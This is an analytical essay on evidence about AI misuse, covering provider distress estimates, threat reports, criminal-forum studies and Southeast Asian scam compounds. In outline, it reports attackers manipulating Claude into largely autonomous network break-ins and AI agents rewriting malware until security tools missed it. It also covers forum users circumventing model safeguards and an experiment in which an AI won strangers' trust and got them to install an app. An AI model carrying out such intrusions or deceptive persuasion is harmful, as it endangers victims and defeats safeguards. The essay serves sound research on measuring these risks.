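The accuracy of the estimates is hard to judge because OpenAI did not publish the size of its sample or how often its classifier is right. The company acknowledges that catching a useful share of such rare cases means accepting false alarms. A false-alarm rate of one message in 100,000 could by itself produce a figure above 0.07 percent among people who send 100 messages a week. The estimates could also be too low. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that the classifier it uses to block content sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. Human reviewers can't make up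 for this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether the model's replies were desirable. This is not a check on the estimates, because the clinicians were not judging whether users were ill.

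The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because some of these users would have become ill anyway. OpenAI could learn more about cause by first releasing each new model to a random subset of its users, then comparing how often signs of distress appear in the two groups over the following weeks.

An updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide, up from 77 percent. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models handled badly, so the remaining 9 percent should not be applied to the 1.2 million users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 percent. It did not publish the starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many remain.

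OpenAI has since reported further gains for a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, whose safe responses improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others. The company does not seem to have published newer estimates of how many users are in distress.

Medical records can supply the diagnosis and outcome that a chat lacks. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at one large medical centre, where 61 percent of the "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first psychotic episode. The article suggests that these patients may be especially vulnerable, but the figure would not support this if about 61 percent of all the centre's patients with psychosis were also in their first episode. A study that linked consenting patients' chats to their medical records could also show whether heavy use began before or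 after the symptoms.

### Threat reports as case series

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish reports on people who have used their models for crime, spying or propaganda. These threat reports are like case series in medicine, which describe several patients and prove that a condition exists without showing how common it is. A threat report can prove that a use occurs, as with the accounts that OpenAI linked to scammers in Cambodia, but it doesn't show how often, because investigators choose which cases to pursue and the company chooses which to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, states that its cases are the most notable and novel the company has found, rather than typical misuse.

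The most disputed case is a spying campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that attackers, whom the company linked to the Chinese state, had manipulated Claude into carrying out break-ins with little human supervision. Some security specialists were sceptical, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). One complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or files that other companies could look for in their own systems.

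Critics also disputed how much of the work Claude had done, as the title of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) indicates. A figure like 90 percent could be a share of commands, hours or decisions, and these shares can differ a lot. If a person picks the target and an agent then runs nine scans, the agent has taken 90 percent of the actions, but the person has made the most important decision.

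*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis by Anthropic, explains more clearly who did what. Claude scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a public server and used stolen credentials to move between systems, deciding for itself what to try next. People set the objectives and directed the final download of the data. If this account is accurate, an AI agent can carry out much of a real break-in, which is important evidence for a risk case. The 90 percent figure is too vague to measure how much labour AI saves.

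Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it includes indicators of compromise for a group, apparently Russian, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting its malware, and rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

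Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals, and that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. This may well be right, but a case series has no comparison group to establish what would have happened without AI. Researchers could test the claim by checking whether similar break-ins before 2025 involved more people or took longer.

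The company also found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but an attacker skilled enough to get around the safeguards might also have avoided detection.

A larger collection of cases still doesn't provide a rate. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques and gave each a risk score out of 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

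Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In principle, better detection could explain all of it. Suppose there are 1,000 minor and 500 serious offenders in each half-year. If Anthropic catches a fifth of each group in the first half, it bans 200 minor and 100 serious accounts, so a third of the banned accounts are serious. If it still catches a fifth of the minor offenders in the second half but now half of the serious ones, it bans 200 minor and 250 serious accounts, and the serious share rises to 56 percent with no change in the offenders.

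Bans also affect which activities appear in the data. Sixty-nine percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5 percent used it to move between systems inside a victim's network. Anthropic may have banned many attackers before they reached that stage, or attackers may want less help with it. To measure a real trend, the company would have to run the same classifier on random samples of traffic from each period and have people check what it flags.

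### What the records leave out

A provider sees only what people do with its own models. Someone it bans can switch to another company, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. A fall in misuse on one service may only mean that offenders have moved elsewhere. Careful offenders have the most reason to switch, so threat reports may mostly describe careless ones.

Even on the provider's own service, the account used for a request may not show who sent it. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, so the requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

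Anthropic's studies with Clio exclude business customers and developers who build Claude into their own software. A welfare office that used Claude to summarise benefit claims would probably be in one of these groups. The studies can therefore show very little about harm to people whose cases an institution handles with Claude, though they can show a good deal about harm to people who chat with it.

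Many harmful requests look harmless. A fraudster and someone with relatives in Brazil may both ask for a friendly message in good Portuguese. Offenders can make detection harder by spreading a job over several chats. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person who came back every night with the same delusion. Linking a user's chats would help with both problems, but it would reduce privacy further.

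A provider can count some of the attempted scams that involve AI, but it can't work out what share of all attempts they make up. It also can't tell how many succeed or how much each victim loses, because a chat log doesn't show what happened afterwards. Banks and police hold some of that information. If a provider gave a bank the text of scam messages it had found, the bank could look for customers who had received them and see how many lost money.

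### Who decides what gets published

AI providers report on their own products, and they decide what to count and whether to publish it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages providers from releasing usage data. A company may be more willing to publish a threat report, because such a report can make its models look powerful and its investigators look effective.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them the clusters and totals.

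The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. This is useful evidence of adoption, since earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations people set the direction, and they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But researchers can't tell from a chat whether people checked the facts before relying on them.

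METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results depend on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI, though the estimates correlate with times measured in an earlier study.

Anthropic kept the right to review the studies for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that could help people misuse Claude. The researchers could otherwise publish what they liked. Anthropic edited or withheld less than 5 percent of the clusters in each study, including descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Publishing those descriptions could help other offenders, but a risk assessor needs them to judge whether the safeguards work. Anthropic could show them to a regulator in confidence.

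A more serious limitation is that the researchers never saw the Claude conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the results with the text. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's data, and the researchers could not check them. Anthropic also picked partners it already knew, and it found the pilot slow and expensive, so it is unclear how many groups it could support.

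Outsiders could check much more without the company releasing any chats. An independent body could choose the random sample and send clinicians or fraud investigators to label some of the conversations on the company's premises, under a duty of confidentiality. It would then publish the classifier's error rates alongside the totals. The error rates alone would make OpenAI's distress estimates far more useful, and reading a few hundred flagged conversations may be enough to estimate what share of the flags are correct. Statistical agencies already let approved researchers work with tax and health records in this way. The body should also set the definitions and publication dates in advance for all providers, so that no company can wait to publish until its figures look good.

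## Studying offenders through their forums

Offenders who don't appear in AI companies' records may still talk about what they do. On criminal forums, people sell stolen data and software, ask for help and argue, mostly under invented names. They discuss tools from many providers, including ones they tried and gave up on. Some forum archives begin long before ChatGPT, so researchers can compare how offenders are adopting AI with how they adopted earlier tools.

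Online ethnography means reading an offenders' forum closely, for long enough to understand its slang, its jokes and what earns respect there. A researcher who reads without taking part sees only what members choose to write, but has the advantage that they are not writing for the researcher.

Counting posts can't replace reading them closely. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes an exchange in which one forum member explains how to write malware with a chatbot, and another replies that if he were a security analyst he would be celebrating, because malware like that would make his job easy. A keyword search would count this as a criminal using AI, but someone who knows the forum would see an experienced member mocking a beginner.

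### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

The study's title refers to two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", one person could run AI agents that do the work of a whole criminal gang. In the more modest future, "vibercrime", offenders would work somewhat faster but their businesses would stay much the same. The word comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it.

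To see which was closer to the truth, Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a database at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre with more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. It covers general hacking forums and specialised ones on subjects such as stolen accounts, cheating in video games and romance scams. The researchers searched it for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". Whenever a post matched, they took the whole thread, because a reply often makes no sense without the post it answers. This gave 808,526 threads. They then dropped those that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

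Many of these threads are probably not about AI, since "model" and "prompt" are ordinary words. The researchers therefore ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, and judged 11 of the resulting 122 topics to be about AI. On six boards devoted to AI, the program did not assign 43.7 percent of the threads to any topic, so the topic counts are a better guide to when interest in a subject rose or fell than to how much discussion there was.

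The researchers could not read all 97,895 threads, so they drew three samples. The first was 300 random threads spread over time and across forums, and the second was another 300 spread across the topics. For the third, they used a language model running on their own computers to label every thread, and took the 2,603 it marked as relevant to vibe coding or "vibe hacking".

Two researchers then coded these 3,203 threads by hand, labelling what they found in each thread and gradually grouping the labels into themes. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours browsing copies of the forums. Five hours is very short for ethnography, but the wider reading was extensive, and Collier and Thomas had published on these communities before.

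### How the language model skewed the sample

The 2,603 threads that the model picked were longer and more detailed than those in the other two samples, and about 80 percent of them were relevant. But Hughes and colleagues concluded that on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture of what offenders do with AI. The model had been told to look for discussions of vibe coding and hacking, so it returned debates among programmers. The other two samples contained far more common uses of AI that did not appear in the model's picks. Anyone who had read only those picks would probably have thought that AI-enabled crime was mostly about writing code.

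The model also failed at finer distinctions. The researchers had it mark threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, which is close to the evidence about uplift that a risk case needs. It marked 106 threads, but when the researchers read them, they found that its specific labels were almost always wrong. An analyst who had cited those threads as cases of uplift would mostly have been citing errors.

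They had tested the instructions on 100 threads and found the results acceptable. But fewer than five of those threads had received either this label or a similar one for changes in working practice, so the test could hardly have revealed the problem. They would have done better to run the model on everything, read 50 threads from each category, and only then decide whether to use the labels.

About four-fifths of the threads the researchers coded still came from the model's sample, so the other 600 are the better guide to what is common. The findings are best treated as a description of how offenders use AI rather than as rates.

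### Where offenders have adopted AI

Adoption was clearest in schemes that already relied on repeating a low-effort task many times. Forum members used models to fill websites with text so that the sites would attract search engine traffic and earn advertising revenue. Others ran social media bots or generated e-books to sell. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work.

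Part of this adoption was a response to losses that AI had caused. Google's AI summaries and people asking chatbots instead of searching had reduced traffic to such websites, so their owners used AI to produce more pages and make up for the lower income from each one.

Some romance scammers tried to use AI to talk to more victims at once. Others used it to make a few conversations more convincing, and one described answering messages in a cloned voice. But forum members also complained that AI was hurting their business, because lonely people were turning to companion chatbots and potential victims had become more suspicious of anything that seemed automated. In the formula for harm, the number of attempts may therefore rise while the chance of success falls, and we cannot tell from forum posts which effect is larger.

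Hughes and colleagues also found people selling fake nude images of women, for as little as a dollar each in 2023. The researchers suggest tracking the price, because sellers can charge more if safeguards on mainstream products make such images harder to produce. This is a clever way to measure safeguards from the outside, although competition among sellers would also affect the price.

AI also helped with programming, but mainly with routine tasks and for people who could already program. Many of the success stories came from members' legal jobs or hobbies. Beginners often could not tell which part of a model's code was broken. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new security flaw.

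Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which sellers advertise as free of safety rules, got much attention. Many forum members asked for free access, but very few described using such a product in a crime. The apparent developers of one eventually wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". An earlier study that Hughes and colleagues cite found that 212 such services ran on only eight underlying systems. Discussion of these chatbots declined from early 2024.

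Forum members tried to get around the safeguards on mainstream models, and from late 2024 they complained that successful methods were hard to find and soon stopped working. The researchers take this as evidence that safeguards make misuse harder even when determined people can defeat them.

### Why capable models did little for beginners

A benchmark could have shown that models of this period wrote useful code, but not that most beginners on these forums had little need for new code. Since the 2000s, sellers have offered cybercrime as a service, so someone who wants to take a website offline can rent the attack. Ready-made scripts for other crimes are cheap or free.

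If an uplift trial's threat model is a beginner committing a common crime, the control group should have the scripts and rented services that a real beginner would use. A chatbot may add very little to those. The usual comparison with internet search is more reasonable for an attack that nobody sells a tool for.

Most of these businesses were held back by the work of finding customers, keeping servers running, moving money and avoiding bans, not by a lack of technical skill. An AI agent that could do all of this work would remove a more important bottleneck than a coding assistant does, but forum members had hardly discussed using agents this way by the end of 2025.

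Other reasons were social. Newcomers joined a forum partly for company and to feel part of a hacker culture. They learned from other members and gained respect by showing skill, and many disliked the idea of talking to a chatbot instead. Some members argued that relying on AI was typical of a "skid", a beginner who runs other people's tools without understanding them. Others worried that using AI was weakening their own abilities.

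Hughes and colleagues think that much of the talk about criminal chatbots was a shared pastime. They compare it to buying hacking gadgets or paying for trivial criminal services, which let newcomers feel like hackers without contributing much to actual crime. If they are right, a count of posts about WormGPT mostly measures enthusiasm for the idea of it. A laboratory trial would miss this, because its volunteers have no reputation to protect or friends to impress on a forum.

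The researchers also noticed that AI could lead to harm even if no criminal uses it. From mid-2025, forum members increasingly feared losing programming work to AI. If many programmers do lose their jobs, some may turn to crime, and they would be more skilled than most people on these forums.

### Evidence from other forums

CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone, so the most skilled offenders may be elsewhere. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) includes some forums that admit people only by invitation or after strict vetting. The researchers got their data from Flare Systems, a security company that collects posts from such forums and employs Paquette. A search for discussions of AI and its malicious uses returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers kept and hand-coded 163 of these, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661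 people on 21 forums.

Dupont and colleagues used the theory of how innovations spread, which divides adoption into stages. People hear of something new, form an opinion, decide whether to take it up, use it, and then keep or drop it. They concluded that in the first half of 2025 criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity, with a small group of innovators ahead of the rest. They too found that AI looked more promising for scams than for malware. Forum users mentioned 27 criminal AI products in the threads, but only six came up more than twice, and some of the products were themselves scams.

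Experienced members warned one another that AI companies monitor conversations and cooperate with the police. This supports the earlier suggestion that fear of arrest is why offenders get less help from AI than volunteers do. But some members also showed signs of serious interest in AI. In March 2025 one of the most exclusive forums opened an AI section at its members' request, and one member wrote that AI was already an integral part of their work.

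Flare sells information about threats, so it would gain more from an alarming result than from this one, which makes the findings more credible. But the agreement with Hughes and colleagues is weaker support than it seems, because both studies rely on what offenders write to one another in the same period. If successful offenders keep quiet, both studies will miss them. Dupont and colleagues excluded sexual images, so their study cannot confirm or contradict the findings on those images.

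A third study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), counted mentions of AI in 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a large dark web forum, up to January 2026. The researchers assigned each community to a stage of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money, and searched for 32 expressions related to AI. Only 1,102 of the posts and comments (0.30 percent) contained one. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community, three were in the community about attacking banks, and five were in the one about laundering.

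Offenders may use AI at the stages where they take the money more often than they mention it, because a fraudster who sends a letter written by a chatbot has no reason to name the chatbot when discussing the bank. Counts of posts are also a poor guide to how many people do something, because 8.8 percent of the accounts wrote 48.4 percent of the content. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a real limit on adoption from a delay, or from offenders' reluctance to discuss their work.

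They also suggest that monitoring the hacking community could give early warning, because the first mentions of AI in the bank and laundering communities came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. But those communities had only three and five mentions in total, so one earlier post could have shortened either lag a lot, which makes the lags too uncertain to plan around.

### Consent, quotations and risks to researchers

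None of the forum members in these studies agreed to take part, and it would have been impossible to ask them all. Hughes and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee and relied on the British Society of Criminology's guidelines, which allow research on publicly accessible online communities without consent, particularly when it concerns collective behaviour rather than individuals. That rule is reasonable for reading old posts, but it would not cover a researcher who joined a private group under a false identity or posted to see how members reacted.

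A study can still hurt the people in it. Anyone can search for an exact quotation and find the account that posted it. Police may be able to identify members this way, many of whom discuss nothing illegal. Hughes and colleagues therefore altered every quotation and did not name the forums. Dupont and colleagues changed only the user names and gave the forum and date for each quotation, which makes the original posts much easier to find. Sundriyal and colleagues named the forum but printed no distinctive quotations.

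When researchers alter quotations, readers can't check whether the new wording kept a joke or a doubt from the original. The Cambridge centre partly solves this by sharing the database with other academics under a licence, so they can compare the quotations with the posts. It would also help if someone outside the team checked a sample of altered quotations before publication.

The researchers face risks too. They may see disturbing material for weeks while reading these forums, and a member who recognises himself in a paper may harass its authors. The Cambridge project offered its researchers mental health support or debriefing sessions. A language model could spare people some of this reading, but sending the posts to a commercial model would pass sensitive data to another company. That was one reason to run the model locally, even though larger commercial models might have sorted the threads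 better.

### What offenders leave unsaid

Suppose researchers read 300 randomly chosen threads and find none in which AI enabled someone to commit a crime they could not have managed before. If the true share of such threads is r, the chance of finding none is

(1 − r)^300

When r is 1 percent, this comes to about 0.05. If the share were any higher, the researchers would have had at least a 95 percent chance of finding a case, so they can be fairly confident that it is below about 1 percent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of threads, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 threads.

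A limit of one percent still allows for almost 1,000 threads in a collection of 97,895. The limit also applies to threads, not offenders. If each thread came from a different offender, and only one in ten of those who succeeded with AI mentioned it, up to about 10 percent of these offenders could have succeeded. If successful offenders never mention it, reading 300 threads sets no limit on how many succeeded, and neither would reading 30,000.

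Offenders have good reasons to keep quiet. A method that works is worth more if competitors don't know about it, and describing it may attract the police. One forum member in 2023 argued that the few who succeed avoid attention while some of the others become "gurus". Those who post may exaggerate because they want to sell something or impress people. Other posts are written by security companies' analysts, who have to contribute to conversations to keep their cover, or by chatbots, which members increasingly use to write posts that build their reputation. These errors bias the evidence in different directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

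Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming cybercrime, a market for AI tools should have appeared on the forums even if the most successful offenders kept quiet. When earlier tools worked, people on the forums soon began selling them, along with guides and technical support. This is a good argument about specialised criminal tools, but a weaker one about ordinary AI products, because offenders who can subscribe to a legal product don't need a criminal market for it. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others generally told them to use a mainstream company's agent.

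A fall in discussion can also mean different things. Talk of using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of success, because people stopped asking once their methods worked. Talk of criminal chatbots also declined, but they see little sign that anyone found those products useful. Both interpretations are plausible, and they rest on what the researchers read in the threads, since post counts alone could not have distinguished the two cases.

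The forums are most informative about beginners, who need help and often ask for it in public, so the best-supported finding is that AI had done little for beginners by the end of 2025. They provide much less evidence about professional fraud groups, and almost none about hackers who work for governments. Providers' threat reports have described state-linked groups using AI agents in real break-ins. This does not contradict the forum studies, because such groups rarely discuss their work on public forums.

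### What changed in 2026

The main sample ends in December 2025, before the much more capable models of 2026, and Hughes and colleagues limit their conclusion to that period. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's news release about the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, omits that limit and the inroads the study did find in spam, bots and some romance scams. A risk case about a model released in late 2026 could use the study as a baseline, but not as evidence of what offenders do with the new model.

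The researchers later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. If the database still covered the same forums, about 11,000 matching threads a month appeared in 2026, compared with about 2,600 before. Mentions of Claude also rose rapidly early in the year. Some of the increase may come from forums or older threads that the centre had since added, and more talk does not necessarily mean more use. The researchers read 575 threads for the update, 548 of which a language model had selected. The update therefore depends even more on the method that produced a misleading sample the first time.

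Most of the other evidence from 2026 comes from security vendors, which sell protection against these attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports, in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, that the vendor Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums and a 67 percent rise in talk of AI agents. The tool runs on stolen access to AI services. Muncaster (2026) reports, in *Infosecurity Europe*, that a speaker from another vendor, Halcyon, described a surge in AI tools for sale on the dark web. These may be early signs of the market that Hughes and colleagues had expected to see if AI were changing cybercrime. But an advertisement shows only that someone hopes to sell a tool, and several criminal AI products from 2025 disappeared within months because few people wanted them.

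The largest number comes from the vendor Flashpoint, which tracked more than 22 million "illicit discussions" involving criminal AI toolkits, according to *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026). The figure depends on what counts as a discussion. If a bot posts the same advertisement in 1,000 chat groups, a simple count will record 1,000 discussions. Before using the figure in a risk case, an analyst should ask Flashpoint how it handles duplicates and how many of the messages a person has read.

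Sophos, also a security vendor, gives a more mixed account. Since January 2026 its researchers have seen more offers to hire or work with specialists who can apply AI for other criminals, but only a limited number of offenders seem to use generative AI for deception. The job offers are better evidence of adoption than general talk, because someone who hires a specialist is prepared to pay. It would be useful to know how many of the jobs were filled and whether the same people advertised again. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Sophos also found that offenders fear losing work to AI. This suggests they take it seriously, though people can fear a technology well before it replaces anyone.

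Forums may also be losing some of their value as a source. *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026) describes offenders turning to the messaging service Telegram as police put pressure on the underground economy. If the more active offenders leave first, AI use could appear to fall on a forum while it actually grows overall. Researchers could check for this by tracking the same kinds of advertisement on both forums and Telegram. To learn about people who never post on either, they need other sources, such as interviews with people who have worked in scam operations.

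## Scam compounds studied by interview, account records and experiment

Criminal groups run many romance and investment scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where workers message strangers all day. Recruiters offered many of these workers ordinary jobs, and the gangs then refused to let them leave. The UN's migration agency warns that gangs have trafficked hundreds of thousands of people into this work, according to the Associated Press' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centers* (2026).

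Researchers have interviewed former scam compound workers, examined the software that compounds buy, and run experiments with volunteers to test whether an AI can win a stranger's trust. OpenAI has also published what it found in the accounts of one operation. These methods have different weaknesses, so the compounds are a good case for checking the findings from each method against the others.

### Interviewing people who got out

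*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior or specialised roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and spoke only to people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. For safety, they made no recordings and instead took detailed notes during and right after each conversation, with interpreters where needed.

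The researchers then coded the interview notes by theme. Two researchers coded the same subset separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coding was consistent, but that doesn't show whether the notes were accurate. Nobody recorded the interviews, so the exact wording of the long quotations in the paper must be a reconstruction.

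People who get out of the compounds may differ from those still inside. One family paid $40,000 for a worker's release, which most families could not do. Survivors also have a reason to play down how willingly they took part, because the police may treat them as offenders. This probably distorts their accounts of recruitment more than their accounts of software.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of a survivor's account. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Kenyan former forced labourer named Okindo describes posing as a wealthy investor to scam American estate agents. A charity involved in his rescue confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, but it could not confirm which software he had used there. His story broadly matched those of about a dozen other forced labourers.

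### What the insiders described

Gressel and colleagues divide a romance scam into three stages. Workers first message large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. They then spend weeks or months building trust with the rest. Finally, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment platform.

The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that its personnel department confirmed. They found that 87 percent of staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of scripted conversation. This figure comes from that division alone, though the paper's abstract applies it to scam labour in general. It is the share of staff whose work AI might take over, and does not measure how much AI has taken over so far.

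The other 13 percent, or about 39 people, extract the money, launder it and run the division. If AI doubled the number of trusting victims, these 39 might not be able to handle them all, and the division would then take in less than twice as much money.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies. One former worker, who spoke no English, preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Some compounds were trying out ways for one worker to hold several AI-assisted conversations at once, but this was much less common.

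The 34 insiders were not a random sample. If they had been, the arithmetic used earlier for forum threads would put the share with daily use above about 91 percent. The paper also does not report how many compounds they came from. If they had all worked in the same five, their accounts would be evidence about only five compounds, and the researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites.

A risk case should also cite 34 interviews for this finding, not 145. The abstract of a follow-up paper, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues' *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (2026), bases the finding of routine ChatGPT use on all 145, but most of those interviews took place before the researchers added their questions about AI. The interview dates are also unclear. The first paper gives both 2022 to 2025 and 2022 to 2024, while the follow-up gives 2022 to 2026 for the same number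 of interviews.

None of the insiders reported that AI ran a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. They said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for access to its models. That is a little surprising, because Anthropic found with Clio that running a model on large amounts of text is cheap. Few workers would have seen their compound's software budget, and the larger costs may come from paying engineers to keep such a system running and losing valuable victims when it makes mistakes.

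Compounds also make money from trafficked workers directly, by charging them inflated prices for basic amenities and demanding thousands of dollars to release them. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds. They may be right, but if gangs profit from holding people, cheaper AI alone may not empty the compounds quickly.

### A week of messages from a person and an AI

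Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the trust-building by having 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI. They had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each conversation. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

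Volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007 for the overall score), and 46 percent installed the app the AI recommended, while 18 percent installed the human's. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so differences in how trusting the volunteers were cannot explain the gap, which is a strength in such a small study.

The result on trust is firmer than the one on apps, although two of the four scales that make up the trust score showed no significant difference. About 10 people (46 percent) installed the AI's app and 4 (18 percent) installed the human's. Whether that gap is statistically significant depends on how many people installed only one of the two. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's and none installed only the human's, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 percent of the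 time. If nobody installed both, the split was ten to four, and the figure is about 18 percent. Only the first case would meet the usual 5 percent standard. The paper calls the gap significant but doesn't report how many people installed both apps.

The two partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle app, and the AI suggested a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. Some volunteers may have wanted a productivity app more, or felt they were doing a friend a favour. Assigning the apps to the partners at random would have avoided this problem.

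Volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, but the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, standing in for people who do this work for months under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. The experiment shows that an AI can beat a briefly trained amateur, but not that it can beat a gang's existing workers.

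Ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study withdrew, for lack of time or interest. Many real targets also escape by losing interest, so the 22 who stayed were probably easier to engage than most. If the ten had stayed and refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been 31 and 13 percent. The volunteers came mostly from one university's community, and the researchers suggest that such people are harder to fool than typical victims because they know more about technology. But the volunteers had also agreed to chat every day, unlike someone who gets an unexpected text from a stranger.

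The volunteers also had good reason to feel safe. Their partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The 46 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many victims would pay.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed something, even if they had explained it away at the time. A useful next experiment would test whether a warning at the start of the week makes people act on such clues.

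### The software that compounds buy

In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) studied scams through the software scammers use. He works for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS and an Associated Press reporter interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines to learn which products they used. C4ADS then downloaded some of the products, examined their code, and searched company registers, website registrations and old advertisements for the people behind them.

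One product, KT Smart Translation, offers four translation services covering more than 100 languages and a chatbot that helps users stay in character. Another product lets scammers manage conversations on 15 platforms from one screen and pass a target to another scammer. A third, CloudSeven, takes screenshots of workers' computers and writes reports on their behaviour. Workers might never learn about some of these functions, and an AI company's chat logs would not show who was watching a worker's screen.

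But a program's code doesn't show how often anyone uses its features. Encryption also hid which models one of the products used. The sellers advertised these products to Chinese businesses that were expanding abroad, so some customers may have been legitimate. Di Girolamo argues that the sellers were probably aiming at criminals, because they hid their identities, advertised heavily on Telegram and offered ways around platforms' restrictions. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what share of the customers were scammers.

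### A Cambodian network in OpenAI's records

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company traced to Cambodia, probably to the area around Poipet. WhatsApp supplied the lead. The users wrote and translated messages for fake personas, and forged documents such as passports and legal notices. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Crime statistics that sort losses by type of scam would therefore split its victims across several categories.

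Some users also did the operation's paperwork in ChatGPT. They kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and made advertisements that promised new recruits flights, meals and visas. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. These records strongly support what survivors have told interviewers, because staff wrote them for their own use rather than for researchers.

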